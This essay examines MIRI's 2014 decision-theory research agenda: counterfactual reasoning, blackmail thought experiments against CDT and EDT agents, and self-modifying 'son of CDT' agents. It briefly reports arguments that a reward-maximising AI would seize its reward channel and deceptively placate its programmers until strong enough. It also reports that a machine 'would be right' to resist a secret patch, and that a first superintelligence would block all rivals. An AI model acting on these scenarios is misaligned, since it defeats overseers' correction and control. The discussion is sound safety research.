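A tractable problem is a concrete one on which people can make progress immediately. The agenda's best evidence of tractability is a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others, who wrote programs that read each other's source code and choose their moves according to what they can prove about their opponent. Some of these programs reliably cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, yet no opponent can exploit them. The agenda also cites Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which does systematically better than CDT. These results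 showed progress, but Soares and Fallenstein were less sure that anyone could solve the problems completely, which matters if a machine's safety depends on a finished theory.

Soares and Fallenstein chose uncrowded problems, meaning ones that few people are working on and that ordinary AI research may not solve. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, because plenty of people already work on it, though it is crucial for reliable systems. They included decision theory although they trace its study back to Pascal and name Abraham Wald, Richard Jeffrey, David Lewis, James Joyce and Judea Pearl among its modern contributors. They argue that none of this work provides a method of counterfactual reasoning that always identifies the best action available to an agent. Decision theory is therefore uncrowded only if MIRI was asking a different question from the philosophers.

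The test of focus is the hardest to pass. Soares and Fallenstein wanted tools that would help people build aligned systems in particular, because they feared that somebody would build a powerful machine before anyone knew how to make it safe. They acknowledge that decision theory and logical uncertainty seem to some people like generic AI research, less relevant to alignment than work on constraining AI or teaching it values. They also admit that progress on their topics might make it easier to design any intelligent system, since an ideal decision theory could give engineers something to approximate.

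MIRI's reply is that the same theory would make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design. People who only want a machine that works can keep adjusting it until it does, but those who want one they can trust need to know what its shortcuts are approximating, and without a theory they will have to rely on intuition. This is a sensible distinction about who needs the theory most, but a theory can help both groups. Soares's 2015 post contains some evidence of that. He reports that the founders of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to start working on general AI. Legg, who co-founded the company, describes in his work how to solve a broad class of learning problems in principle, which is the sort of result MIRI wanted. If theory of this kind encourages people to build powerful machines, its benefit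 to safety has to outweigh that effect, and MIRI does not try to compare the two in the agenda.

The remaining test is whether people could safely leave the problem to machines. They could delegate computer vision, because a capable automated engineer with poor eyesight would have its own reasons to improve it. They could not rely on a machine with a motive for deceiving them to design machines that don't deceive. In this respect, decision theory seems more like vision than deception, since nearly any agent would want to make better decisions. The agenda's reason for keeping it in human hands is instead that nobody should delegate a task before understanding it. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone who doesn't would struggle to say what they wanted. The companion paper addresses the harder question of whether a machine would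 repair its own decision theory without being asked.

By July 2015, MIRI required problems to be tractable, uncrowded and "critical", meaning that people could not safely delegate them. It no longer had a separate test of focus, though its 2015 definition of "uncrowded" took into account whether ordinary work on making AI more capable was likely to address the problem. The change made MIRI's list easier to defend, because a problem could meet all three criteria even if solving it would help everyone building AI.

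### Two technical problems

Soares and Fallenstein state two open problems in decision theory. Both arise because an agent that is a fixed program will take only one action, yet has to evaluate the actions it won't take.

Soares and Fallenstein call the general problem the **theory of counterfactuals**. The problem is to find a theory of counterfactual reasoning that would let someone write down a procedure that always identifies the best action available to a given agent, in a given environment, with respect to given preferences. The procedure has to work for every agent and environment, including environments in which it is hard to say where the agent stops and the rest of the world begins. They note that the theory would also cover game theory, and that the label "decision theory" is secondary. Like Shannon's player, the procedure could be far too slow to run, and engineers could still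 use it to understand what they are approximating.

The more specific problem is logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow about other algorithms if a given deterministic procedure selected a different action from the one it really selects. If another machine runs an exact copy of the procedure, its output would presumably change too. The agenda has no rule for deciding whether the output would also change if the other machine ran the same algorithm in a different programming language, or an algorithm that gives the same answer only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein expect the question to come up in practice because real agents will deal with others who predict them well but imperfectly, and some of those predictions will depend on the agent's reasoning without being caused by its action.

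The research agenda argues that a general theory of decision-making probably requires a method for handling logical counterfactuals. It also argues that the theory needs progress on logical uncertainty, and gives the example of a box containing an elaborate contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the contraption works and still be unable to calculate where the ball will land. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows. An agent considering its own options has a similar difficulty. If it knows its own program, supposing that it will do something other than what the program does contradicts what it knows, so it needs a disciplined way to reason about such impossible cases.

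A researcher could make progress on either problem without mentioning superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein think the problems matter for alignment because of a further claim about what happens if nobody solves them.

### Enough to build, not enough to align

According to the research agenda, unsatisfactory methods of counterfactual reasoning, such as Pearl's causal method, seem powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system, but a system that used them could systematically act in undesirable ways even if it were otherwise aligned.

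The argument for working on decision theory early requires causal reasoning to have a flaw small enough that a machine using it could still outperform people, but large enough to be dangerous. If causal reasoning were too weak to support superintelligence, anyone who built one would have already solved the problem of counterfactuals, and alignment researchers could use their solution. Nobody would need anything better if causal reasoning were good enough to be safe.

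Such a flaw is possible. As Yudkowsky had accepted, CDT does as well as any method when outcomes depend only on actions the agent has already taken. A machine that used it might design drugs or run a company very well and still choose badly when dealing with someone who could predict it. But the agenda gives only one example, in which a machine that reasons causally plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. The agenda does not explain how this would harm people, and it leaves the other cases to the companion paper.

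The agenda makes the same kind of argument about world-models, where the danger is clearer. Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by how much reward it collects through its observations. Soares and Fallenstein admire the measure but argue that agents that score well on it would tend to seize control of the channel that delivers the reward. If programmers punished such an agent for trying, it would learn to placate them until it was strong enough to succeed. Solving the wrong problem might therefore make a machine both very capable and very dangerous.

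In their closing discussion, Soares and Fallenstein say that a system whose only fault is causal reasoning "could" act in undesirable ways. Right beside this claim, they warn that systems built from poorly understood heuristics are unlikely to be aligned. That warning does not cover CDT, which is understood well enough that philosophers can say fairly precisely on which problems it gives contested answers. The agenda therefore gives a reason for concern about machines that use CDT, but it does not predict that they would probably be misaligned.

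### The draft and the new title

Soares and Fallenstein revised the agenda after MIRI first released it, and most of the changes toned it down. The introduction reprinted in MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, called it "necessary" to gain a solid theoretical understanding of why confidence in a system is justified. A later draft, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), called this only "important". That draft still said that "the theory" must come first in safety-critical applications, but the final text requires only "certain theoretical insights" to come first. The draft also said that progress on the agenda's topics would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, which the final text changed to "markedly" easier. The description of causal reasoning changed from "unsatisfactory" to "suboptimal", though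 the claim about it stayed the same.

The revision weakened parts of the agenda, but it added the sentence about "theoretical prerequisites." Soares and Fallenstein also moved the four criteria from the end to the beginning, so that readers would see the reasons for choosing these topics before the topics themselves.

The most important cut was a passage about delegation. In the draft, as in the companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein discussed having a machine develop a better decision theory. In the draft's version, the machine would meanwhile be restricted to areas where people trusted its decisions. They answered that current knowledge was insufficient even for this indirect approach. The final text keeps the general warning against delegating a task one doesn't understand, but it no longer discusses leaving decision theory to a machine, one of the most obvious alternatives to MIRI's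 plan.

In 2016, MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda, which was due to appear in a Springer anthology in 2017, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a new research programme on aligning advanced machine learning systems and said that half of its team would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. The resulting agenda, announced in July in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), surveyed eight research areas and asked how to keep learning systems aligned with their operators as they become more intelligent and autonomous.

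The new name also described the work better. MIRI explained on its page for the retitled agenda that little was known about how superintelligent systems would be designed, so the research concentrated on the concepts and theory most likely to be useful later. In August, MIRI (2016) reported that the machine learning programme was mainly about error tolerance and value specification. Decision theory remained part of the older agenda, which now took up about half of the researchers' time.

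## 2014: copies, predictors and blackmail

The agenda's warning about causal reasoning is based on cases in its companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which MIRI released on 16 December 2014 as the second of six reports on the agenda's topics. In the main cases, either someone else knows how the machine makes decisions or the machine faces a program that decides exactly as it does. In the abstract of *Why ain't you rich?*, a talk at Purdue University that year, Soares wrote that philosophers' theories of rational decision have "undesirable consequences" when applied to machine intelligence.

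### A game against a copy

Two identical, deterministic programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that the other is identical to it, and they can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

An agent that follows CDT notes that its move can't affect the other program's move. It therefore gives the other program some fixed probability p of cooperating, and uses the same p whichever move it is considering:

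- Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p.
- Defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting pays 1 more than cooperating for every value of p, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

Soares and Fallenstein think the agent's mistake is to hold p fixed. The agent then gives weight to outcomes in which one program cooperates and the other defects, which two identical deterministic programs in the same position can't produce. Without those outcomes, the agent has to choose between payoffs of 2 and 1.

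Many decision theorists don't accept that this is a mistake. Gibbard and Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce all held that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy, because the agent gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein agree that defecting is right in one case, when a programmer can edit one of the programs after the copying but before the game, because her edit doesn't change the other program. But they think she should make the program cooperate if she is writing it before anybody copies it, and that an agent already in the game should also cooperate if its opponent is certain to act identically.

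CDT is also the theory engineers are most likely to build into an AI without thinking about it. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the academic standard and find versions of it in statistics, economics and the "decision networks" of many existing AI programs.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the copy need not be perfect, in answer to the common objection that nobody plays against a perfect copy of herself. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability m, whichever move the agent makes, then cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3 × (1 − m) = 3 − 2m. When the opponent matches 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The two are equal when m is 75%, and below that the agent should defect.

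The threshold depends on the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares later used a version in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the match rate is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "whichever move the agent makes". An opponent who cooperates nine times out of ten regardless of what the agent does will also match a cooperator 90% of the time, but against him cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.8. To know which calculation applies, the agent has to know why the moves match, and a record of past games can't show that by itself.

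### Who could predict a machine?

Soares and Fallenstein's most practical example is a machine that deals with its own programmers, who know its inner workings intimately. The machine, they write, "could well find itself embroiled in a Prisoner's Dilemma" with them. It faces a Newcomb-like problem even if the programmers can predict its move with only 90% accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein expect such problems wherever others know something about how an agent decides and act on their predictions.

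In the programmers' example, the programmers must predict the machine accurately and also cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection. Otherwise the machine loses nothing by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein don't say what the game would be about. A machine that shared its programmers' goals would have little to gain by exploiting them, so the example fits a misaligned machine better than the "otherwise aligned" one in the agenda's warning. That warning fits the blackmail cases better, because a machine with good goals can still hand over its money to outsiders who understand how it decides.

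Soares's blog post *Newcomblike problems are the norm* argued more generally that most decisions people make about one another are slightly Newcomb-like, because people constantly leak information about what they will do through their faces, voices and habits, and others act on it. For example, when he worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he pitched it differently to each, based on how he expected them to decide.

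His example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if she acts timidly, and if she acts boldly the interviewer laughs at her, which is worth −$10. Once she is in the room, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly and is sometimes $10 better, so CDT tells her to be timid. But in Soares's setting, a candidate who knows she will be timid comes across as shy and doesn't get the job.

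Several readers thought Soares had overstated his case. One pointed out that the signals would have to change if the person's disposition changed. Correlation with the decision isn't enough, because smoking correlates with the lesion too. Soares had included this condition in a parenthesis, but not all of his examples clearly meet it. Another reader noted that a face shows only what someone intends at the time. A hitchhiker may look honest to the driver, then hear a persuasive argument for not paying when he reaches town. A third suspected that an agent needs only a good model of reputations, not a new decision theory. Soares conceded that people usually handle these situations well, because they care about honour, fairness and what others think of them.

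In a comment reprinted on the economics site Econlib, Yudkowsky suggested that an efficient market, without reading anyone's face, may predict people so well that raising rates today causes a reaction several years earlier. But the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued, in the abstract of a talk called *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, that cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description, without deciding which rule is right.

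Briggs's claim is plausible for people, whose faces don't reliably show what they will do. It is less plausible for software, which other people can copy and run. But if a reasoner can't foresee everything that a more intelligent agent will do, as the agenda holds in its discussion of Vingean reflection, a human researcher can't in general predict a superintelligence. The blackmail cases, however, only require a researcher to answer one yes-or-no question about a simple situation. Someone who knew that a machine followed CDT could do that without understanding anything else about its plans.

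Soares and Fallenstein's other reply to the realism objection does not depend on how common such cases are. They wanted a formal way to identify the best available decision, and they thought exploring extreme cases would help. This reply is consistent with their method in the agenda. It justifies studying perfect copies in theory, but it does not show that someone building a machine should expect trouble from them.

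### Paying for good news

EDT does well against a copy, because an agent that cooperates learns from this that its copy does too. Soares and Fallenstein object that EDT also responds to correlations that give the agent no influence over anything. David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a problem with evidential decision theory (EDT) using an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray hits the agent and makes it do the opposite of what it had chosen, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes it almost always takes the $1. It then expects that if it takes the $100, a cosmic ray is almost certainly responsible and it will end up about $900 poorer. So it takes the $1, which keeps its belief true. The usual way to stop EDT from dividing by zero is to let the agent be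 slightly uncertain about what it will do, but the example shows that the resulting conditional probabilities can still lead it to the worse choice.

In the cosmic ray case, the agent's own odd beliefs are to blame. In the companion paper's main case against EDT, **Evidential Blackmail**, another person takes advantage of the agent. A machine has grown rich on the stock market. It hears a rumour about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An AI researcher, known to be honest and able to predict the machine perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She also predicts whether the machine would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message only if exactly one of these is true:

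(a) There is no scandal, and the machine will pay.

(b) There is a scandal, and the machine will not pay.

The message explains all this and asks for $100 million.

Suppose the message arrives and the machine follows EDT. If it pays, (a) must be true, so there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, (b) must be true, so there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The machine therefore pays. But the researcher's message did not affect whether the scandal happened, so the machine gives away $100 million for nothing.

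The cost becomes clear when one compares machines that always pay with machines that always refuse, including the occasions on which no message comes.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that pays | Gets the message, loses $100 million | Gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Machine that refuses | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

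Both machines suffer a scandal equally often, but the one that pays gets the message in nearly every case, because the researcher knows it will pay, while the other hardly ever gets it. An agent that follows CDT refuses, since paying can't affect whether there was a scandal.

Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor for simplicity, and with these sums the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the researcher is right nine times out of ten, whether or not there is a scandal. Because scandals are so rare, most messages that reach a refusing machine then come from wrong predictions, and the chance of a scandal, given the message and a refusal, is only 3.5%. Refusing costs $5.2 million on average and paying costs slightly more than $100 million, so a machine that follows EDT also refuses. The researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time for that machine to pay.

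A predictor who demands less money can be much less accurate and still get paid. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case with a homeowner who hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and a predictor who asks for $1,000. If termites are as unlikely as the scandal was, an owner who follows EDT pays even if the predictor is right only 54% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents are "systematically exploitable". This is true in their version even with poor predictors, but in the $100 million version only with nearly perfect ones.

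The termite version is now usually called XOR blackmail, a name MIRI used in 2017. "XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky dislikes the name, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Termite dilemma* records his objection that this isn't blackmail in the normal sense. The predictor makes no threat and didn't put the termites there. She profits by arranging that anyone who would pay gets the letter only when they have no termites, so the letter is good news to them.

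### How defenders of EDT reply

The tickle defence, a repair to EDT that lets an agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't work against XOR blackmail. Once the letter has arrived, exactly one of "I pay" and "I have termites" is true, however well the agent knows itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an agent with perfect self-knowledge pays. They say that ratification, Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should choose only what it would still endorse on learning that it was about to choose it, doesn't help either. An agent that already expects to pay still prefers paying.

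*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) reports arguments that both of these repairs fail to reconcile EDT with CDT. It then takes up a newer theory by Simon Huttegger, which models the agent's deliberation and does reconcile them. A defender of EDT who accepted such a theory would have to accept CDT's answers in Newcomb-like problems.

A more direct defence of paying compares only the machines that have received the researcher's message. Those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million, so the payers end up richer. People use the same kind of argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein get the opposite result by also counting the machines that never receive a message. That is the right comparison for somebody deciding which machine to build. Philosophers later questioned whether it is also the right one for judging the choice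 a machine makes after the message arrives.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail does count against EDT, but they constructed a case that needs no unusual predictor. Kidnappers flip a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. After the flip, he sits through two rounds in which a light flashes. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and green 90% of the time if heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee a red light in any later round. He then forgets what happened. He knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

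If John never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light he sees might be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence of torture. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, the chance falls to about 86.7%. Since John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, under EDT he should pay. Yet people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Paying only makes them see more red lights, which lowers the chance of torture given any one of them.

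The tickle defence also fails in this case, because what matters is what John does, not what he feels inclined to do. But Isaacs and Levinstein admit that requiring ratification would plausibly change EDT's answer, though they have independent doubts about that requirement. They also report that the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, applies the charge of behaving like an ostrich only to theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill. EDT doesn't recommend this. Isaacs and Levinstein's calculation strengthens the case that somebody could exploit an agent that follows EDT exactly. Like Soares and Fallenstein's, it describes an ideal agent, so it doesn't show that a machine people build would decide this way.

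### Giving in to a threat

CDT responds correctly to the message about the scandal, but it gives in to a real threat. In **Counterfactual Blackmail**, the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the machine at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus waits a day, and only a $100 million payment from the machine will stop it. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the machine will pay. As before, she can predict the machine perfectly from its source code.

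Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays, because paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. An agent that follows EDT also pays, because it too starts from the fact that the virus is out. The researcher releases the virus because she can foresee that the agent will pay. If the agent were one that refused, she would foresee that too and would not release the virus, and the agent would lose nothing.

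Even a researcher who was not especially cautious would release the virus only if she thought the chance of payment was above 60%, because she would gain $100 million if the machine paid and lose $150 million if it didn't. A machine known to refuse even half the time would therefore be safe from her.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a person choosing between a machine that always pays blackmail and one that never does would choose the one that never pays. As in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends the same choice before the prediction but not after it. UDT removes the conflict by having the agent choose its whole policy in advance. In another variant, Retro Blackmail, the researcher has an old copy of the machine's code, which matters for whether the machine could fix the problem by itself.

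The obvious worry about a policy of refusing is that some blackmailers make bad predictions or none. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised this worry against Yudkowsky and Soares's later theory. He imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying $1 once to a blackmailer who is very reliable but not infallible. Schwarz says that of course this person should pay, and that it is no use telling him that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because he is being blackmailed now.

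In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing to pay is the better policy only if a reputation for refusing prevents more than a third of the threats. If a machine that pays is threatened with probability y and a machine that refuses is threatened with probability x, the first expects to lose 100y million dollars and the second 150x million. Refusing is therefore better only if x is less than two-thirds of y. Against a blackmailer who ignores predictions, x equals y, and refusing costs an extra $50 million each time the machine is threatened.

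Schwarz's figures make the requirement much stricter. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, refusing is better only if a refuser faces fewer than one threat for every million that a payer would face. So the companion paper's case shows that refusing is the better policy against a cautious blackmailer who predicts well, but it doesn't support a general rule against paying. Soares and Fallenstein didn't propose one. On their approach, the best policy depends on how the blackmailer decides, and an agent would have no reason to refuse a blackmailer who ignored predictions.

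Schwarz also questions whether any of this requires a new decision theory. He would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about more than its own payoff and has "a vengeful streak" that makes it want to punish blackmailers. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a machine that valued frustrating the researcher at more than $50 million would refuse, and she would know it. In the game against a copy, an agent that gave the other player's payoff more than half as much weight as its own would cooperate whatever the other did. Schwarz thinks agents like this would do well in a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem practically never arises.

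This is a serious alternative, and evolution seems to have done something like it with people. But it changes the AI's goals, and its builders may want it to have exactly the goals they chose. A machine that will pay $50 million to spite one blackmailer may also be vindictive when spite deters nobody. Its builders would have to keep its spite within bounds, which is itself an alignment problem.

Commitment can also work against the machine. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which a person and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The machine uses UDT and can simulate the person completely. The person reasons that the machine will predict whatever she does, so she writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes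 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. She wins $9 because the machine could predict her, even though she couldn't have predicted it in detail.

Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that an agent could do worse by being the better predictor. The same could happen with the virus. If the researcher could bind herself to release it whatever she expected the machine to do, and the machine knew this, it would lose more by refusing than by paying. If each side bound itself without knowing what the other had done, the virus would go off and both would lose $150 million. A policy of refusing protects a machine only if the blackmailer learns of or predicts that policy before she commits herself.

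## 2014: would a self-improving system repair its own decision theory?

One reply to the blackmail cases is that a clever machine that can edit its own code will notice that its decision procedure loses it money, and will replace that procedure. Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, as Skyrms pointed out in 1982, so the programmers could apparently leave decision theory to the machine, and studying it beforehand would not be necessary for alignment.

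Soares and Fallenstein raise this objection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and partly concede it. They agree that an intelligent system would generally have reason to improve its decision-making, and that a self-modifying agent that started with CDT or EDT would get rid of much of the bad behaviour in their examples. In the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares argues that a powerful enough machine built to use CDT would stop using it "in short order". The companion paper adds that the decision theory the machine adopted instead would still be unsatisfactory.

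### Two chances to rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an ideal CDT agent, which knows everything relevant about the world and evaluates every option. Nobody could build one, but engineers might build machines that approximate it. The agent is going to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as before. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its code.
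2. Somebody copies the agent.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite their own code.
4. They play the game.

At step 1, the copy doesn't exist yet, and it will have whatever code the agent has at the time of copying. If the agent leaves its code alone, both programs will defect and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. So an agent using CDT will choose to stop using it, which proves that CDT is not reflectively stable.

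Now suppose the agent didn't rewrite itself at step 1. By step 3, changing its own code can't affect the copy's code. By the same calculation as in the game itself, not rewriting is worth 1 more to the agent than rewriting, however likely the copy is to cooperate, so the agent leaves its code alone. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

At steps 1 and 3, the agent faces the same game and wants the highest payoff for itself, but it can affect the copy's behaviour only at step 1.

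### A target that drifts

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences don't settle which action is best for it, even if it maximises expected utility perfectly, because the answer also depends on how it constructs counterfactuals. They call its preferences and its method of constructing counterfactuals, taken together, its optimization target. At step 1, the CDT agent's target is the highest payoff, holding fixed whatever it can't affect from step 1 onwards. At step 3, its target is the highest payoff, holding fixed whatever it can't affect from step 3 onwards, which now includes the copy. The target drifts because the agent can causally affect less and less of the world over time.

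The agent can foresee this drift and wants to prevent it. At step 1, it would give up as much as 1 unit to bind its later self to cooperate. EDT has a similar instability, as we saw with the agent who would pay to keep itself from later choosing chocolate ice cream.

This extends the Gandhi argument from goals to decision methods. An agent judges any change to itself by the standards it has at the time, including its way of constructing counterfactuals. It will look for better ways to meet those standards and try to keep them from changing, but it has no reason to adopt different standards that somebody else considers better.

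Soares and Fallenstein respond to the idea that any capable machine would want to improve its decision theory, just as it would want to improve its eyesight. A machine with poor eyesight can tell by its own standards that a new camera helps it, but a machine that follows CDT uses CDT to evaluate a new decision theory.

### The son of CDT

Soares and Fallenstein also conclude that if the agent rewrites itself at time t, it will choose a successor that always does what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. This successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but it does as badly as the original agent in those that began earlier.

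People who discuss these questions now call the successor "son of CDT". Arbital's wiki entry *Son of CDT* describes how it would handle Newcomb's problem. Suppose the rewrite happens at noon. If the predictor bases her prediction on the new code, the successor takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If she read the old code that morning and worked out what the agent would become, the successor takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The successor's choice depends on whether her information comes from before or after the rewrite, not on when she makes the prediction.

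According to Arbital, the successor treats the moment of the rewrite as having "magical significance", and any agents it builds will treat that moment the same way. Noon is a dividing line no designer would have picked, and it is there only because a CDT agent first had the chance to edit itself then.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has argued instead that the successor could be almost anything, because the CDT agent will build whatever suits the world it expects. If it expected others to reward agents that choose alphabetically, it would build one that does. The companion paper's description fits best if other agents respond only to what the successor does.

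An agent like this might seem good enough, because its programmers could let it rewrite itself on its first day and expect it to do well on every problem that began after that.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein reply that anybody with the machine's original source code can put it in a problem that began before the rewrite. Their example is **Retro Blackmail**. The researcher has the same virus as in Counterfactual Blackmail, makes the same demand and is just as cautious about releasing it, but this time she has the machine's original code. After she gets the code, but before she decides about the virus, the machine has a chance to rewrite itself, and she allows for this in her prediction.

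The machine could install a patch that made it refuse her demand. If it would do so, she can tell from its original code and won't release the virus, so the machine loses nothing.

A machine that follows CDT reasons that her prediction depends on its original code, which it can no longer affect, so it treats the chance that she releases the virus as fixed.

| | She releases the virus | She doesn't |
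|---|---|---|
| Machine installs the patch | Loses $150 million | Loses nothing |
| Machine doesn't install it | Loses $100 million | Loses nothing |

The patch never helps in this table, and it sometimes costs $50 million, so the machine doesn't install it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the machine had already turned itself into a son of CDT, she would still get the money, because her information comes from before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein add that the machine would turn down the patch even if it could install it before she got the code, because editing itself would not change the original code.

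The machine might even pay to avoid the patch. Suppose it is certain that the program the researcher is analysing will turn down the patch, and therefore that she will release the virus. It then expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it would pay up to $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein use a price of $49 million. A machine that paid this and then paid the researcher would lose $149 million, and would calculate that it had saved $1 million. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that the researcher would release the virus, it would pay up to $5 million.

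Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with an agent that recognises that the program the researcher is analysing started out as itself. Since that program faces the same choice, the agent reasons, it will reach the same conclusion. If the agent installs the patch, so does the program, and the researcher leaves the agent alone. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that formalised this reasoning, which is not endorsed by CDT or by any theory a CDT agent would switch to.

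The patch protects the machine only if the researcher's prediction takes it into account. If somebody else installed it in secret, she would still expect the machine to pay and would release the virus, and the machine would lose $150 million. The machine would be right to resist a secret patch, just as a programmer who can edit one of two copies before they play should make it defect. If somebody showed her the patched code before she acted, installing the patch would affect what she did, and CDT would recommend it. CDT goes wrong only when she correctly predicts what the machine will choose and the machine has no way to influence her. So she has a reason not to look at the current code or read the machine's messages, since a machine that could influence her would install the patch.

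### Who would use the old code?

An AI company probably keeps old versions of its systems, and employees or thieves might have copies, so somebody could plausibly have the original code. She would probably struggle to predict from it what a superintelligence will do after it has learned a great deal and rewritten itself many times, but she may not need to predict much. If every machine that starts with CDT ends up paying, she only needs to know that this one started with CDT, which she could learn from a published description of the design.

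The researcher also has to threaten the machine with something it can't prevent. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that only payment will stop the virus, but a superintelligence able to amass so much money might find the virus, or the researcher, first. A lone human isn't very likely to hold such a machine to ransom with an old copy of its code.

A rival AI is a more plausible one. In a 2018 discussion with Cohen, Yudkowsky made this case using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer uses CDT and the other player uses a logical decision theory, Yudkowsky's term for a family that includes TDT and UDT. The proposer can predict that the other player will refuse any offer below $9.99, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, because a cent is better than nothing.

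Yudkowsky argued that the proposer can't escape by building a tougher successor. The other AI has already worked out what a CDT agent would build and decided to refuse low offers from that successor too. The CDT agent treats this decision as fixed, so it builds a successor that gives in.

Cohen doubted that the other AI could say which agents counted as successors, since a CDT agent can cause others to exist in any number of ways. He set out the difficulty case by case:

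- The other AI might exploit every agent that came into existence after some CDT agent did. But there are already people who follow CDT, so it would exploit everyone.
- It might exploit only agents that CDT agents had made on purpose, and whatever those agents made on purpose. It would then exploit any AI whose designers had a causal decision theorist among their ancestors, unless one of the births in between was an accident.
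- If it spared some kinds of agent, the CDT agent would build one of those.

He also pointed out that punishing an agent for its ancestry seems to break MIRI's own rule that an agent's results in a fair problem depend only on what it does.

Yudkowsky replied that son of CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, so it is as easy to exploit as CDT itself. Cohen's argument is strong if the other AI examines the agent it is bargaining with, because a tough agent then gets a better deal and a CDT agent will build a tough successor. Yudkowsky's argument requires the other AI to choose its policy by reasoning about the original agent, and to keep that policy whatever successor it meets. If the successor was tough, the other AI would get nothing. An AI might bargain this way, but nobody has much evidence on whether one would.

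### Costly or catastrophic?

The machine in Retro Blackmail loses $100 million, which is a large loss but not the catastrophe that Soares and Fallenstein warn about in their introduction, where a superintelligence makes a poor decision at a critical moment. For that to happen, the machine would have to control something more important than money, and somebody dangerous would have to extort it. One example would be a machine responsible for defending people against hostile AIs. The companion paper doesn't include such a case.

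Cohen, who said he shared MIRI's views on nearly everything else, was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence would turn out well even if it used CDT. He thought the first such machine would stop anyone from ever building something capable of challenging it. A machine that couldn't do that would leave people unsafe anyway, he argued, and once people knew how to build one that could, they would gain nothing more by giving it a better decision theory.

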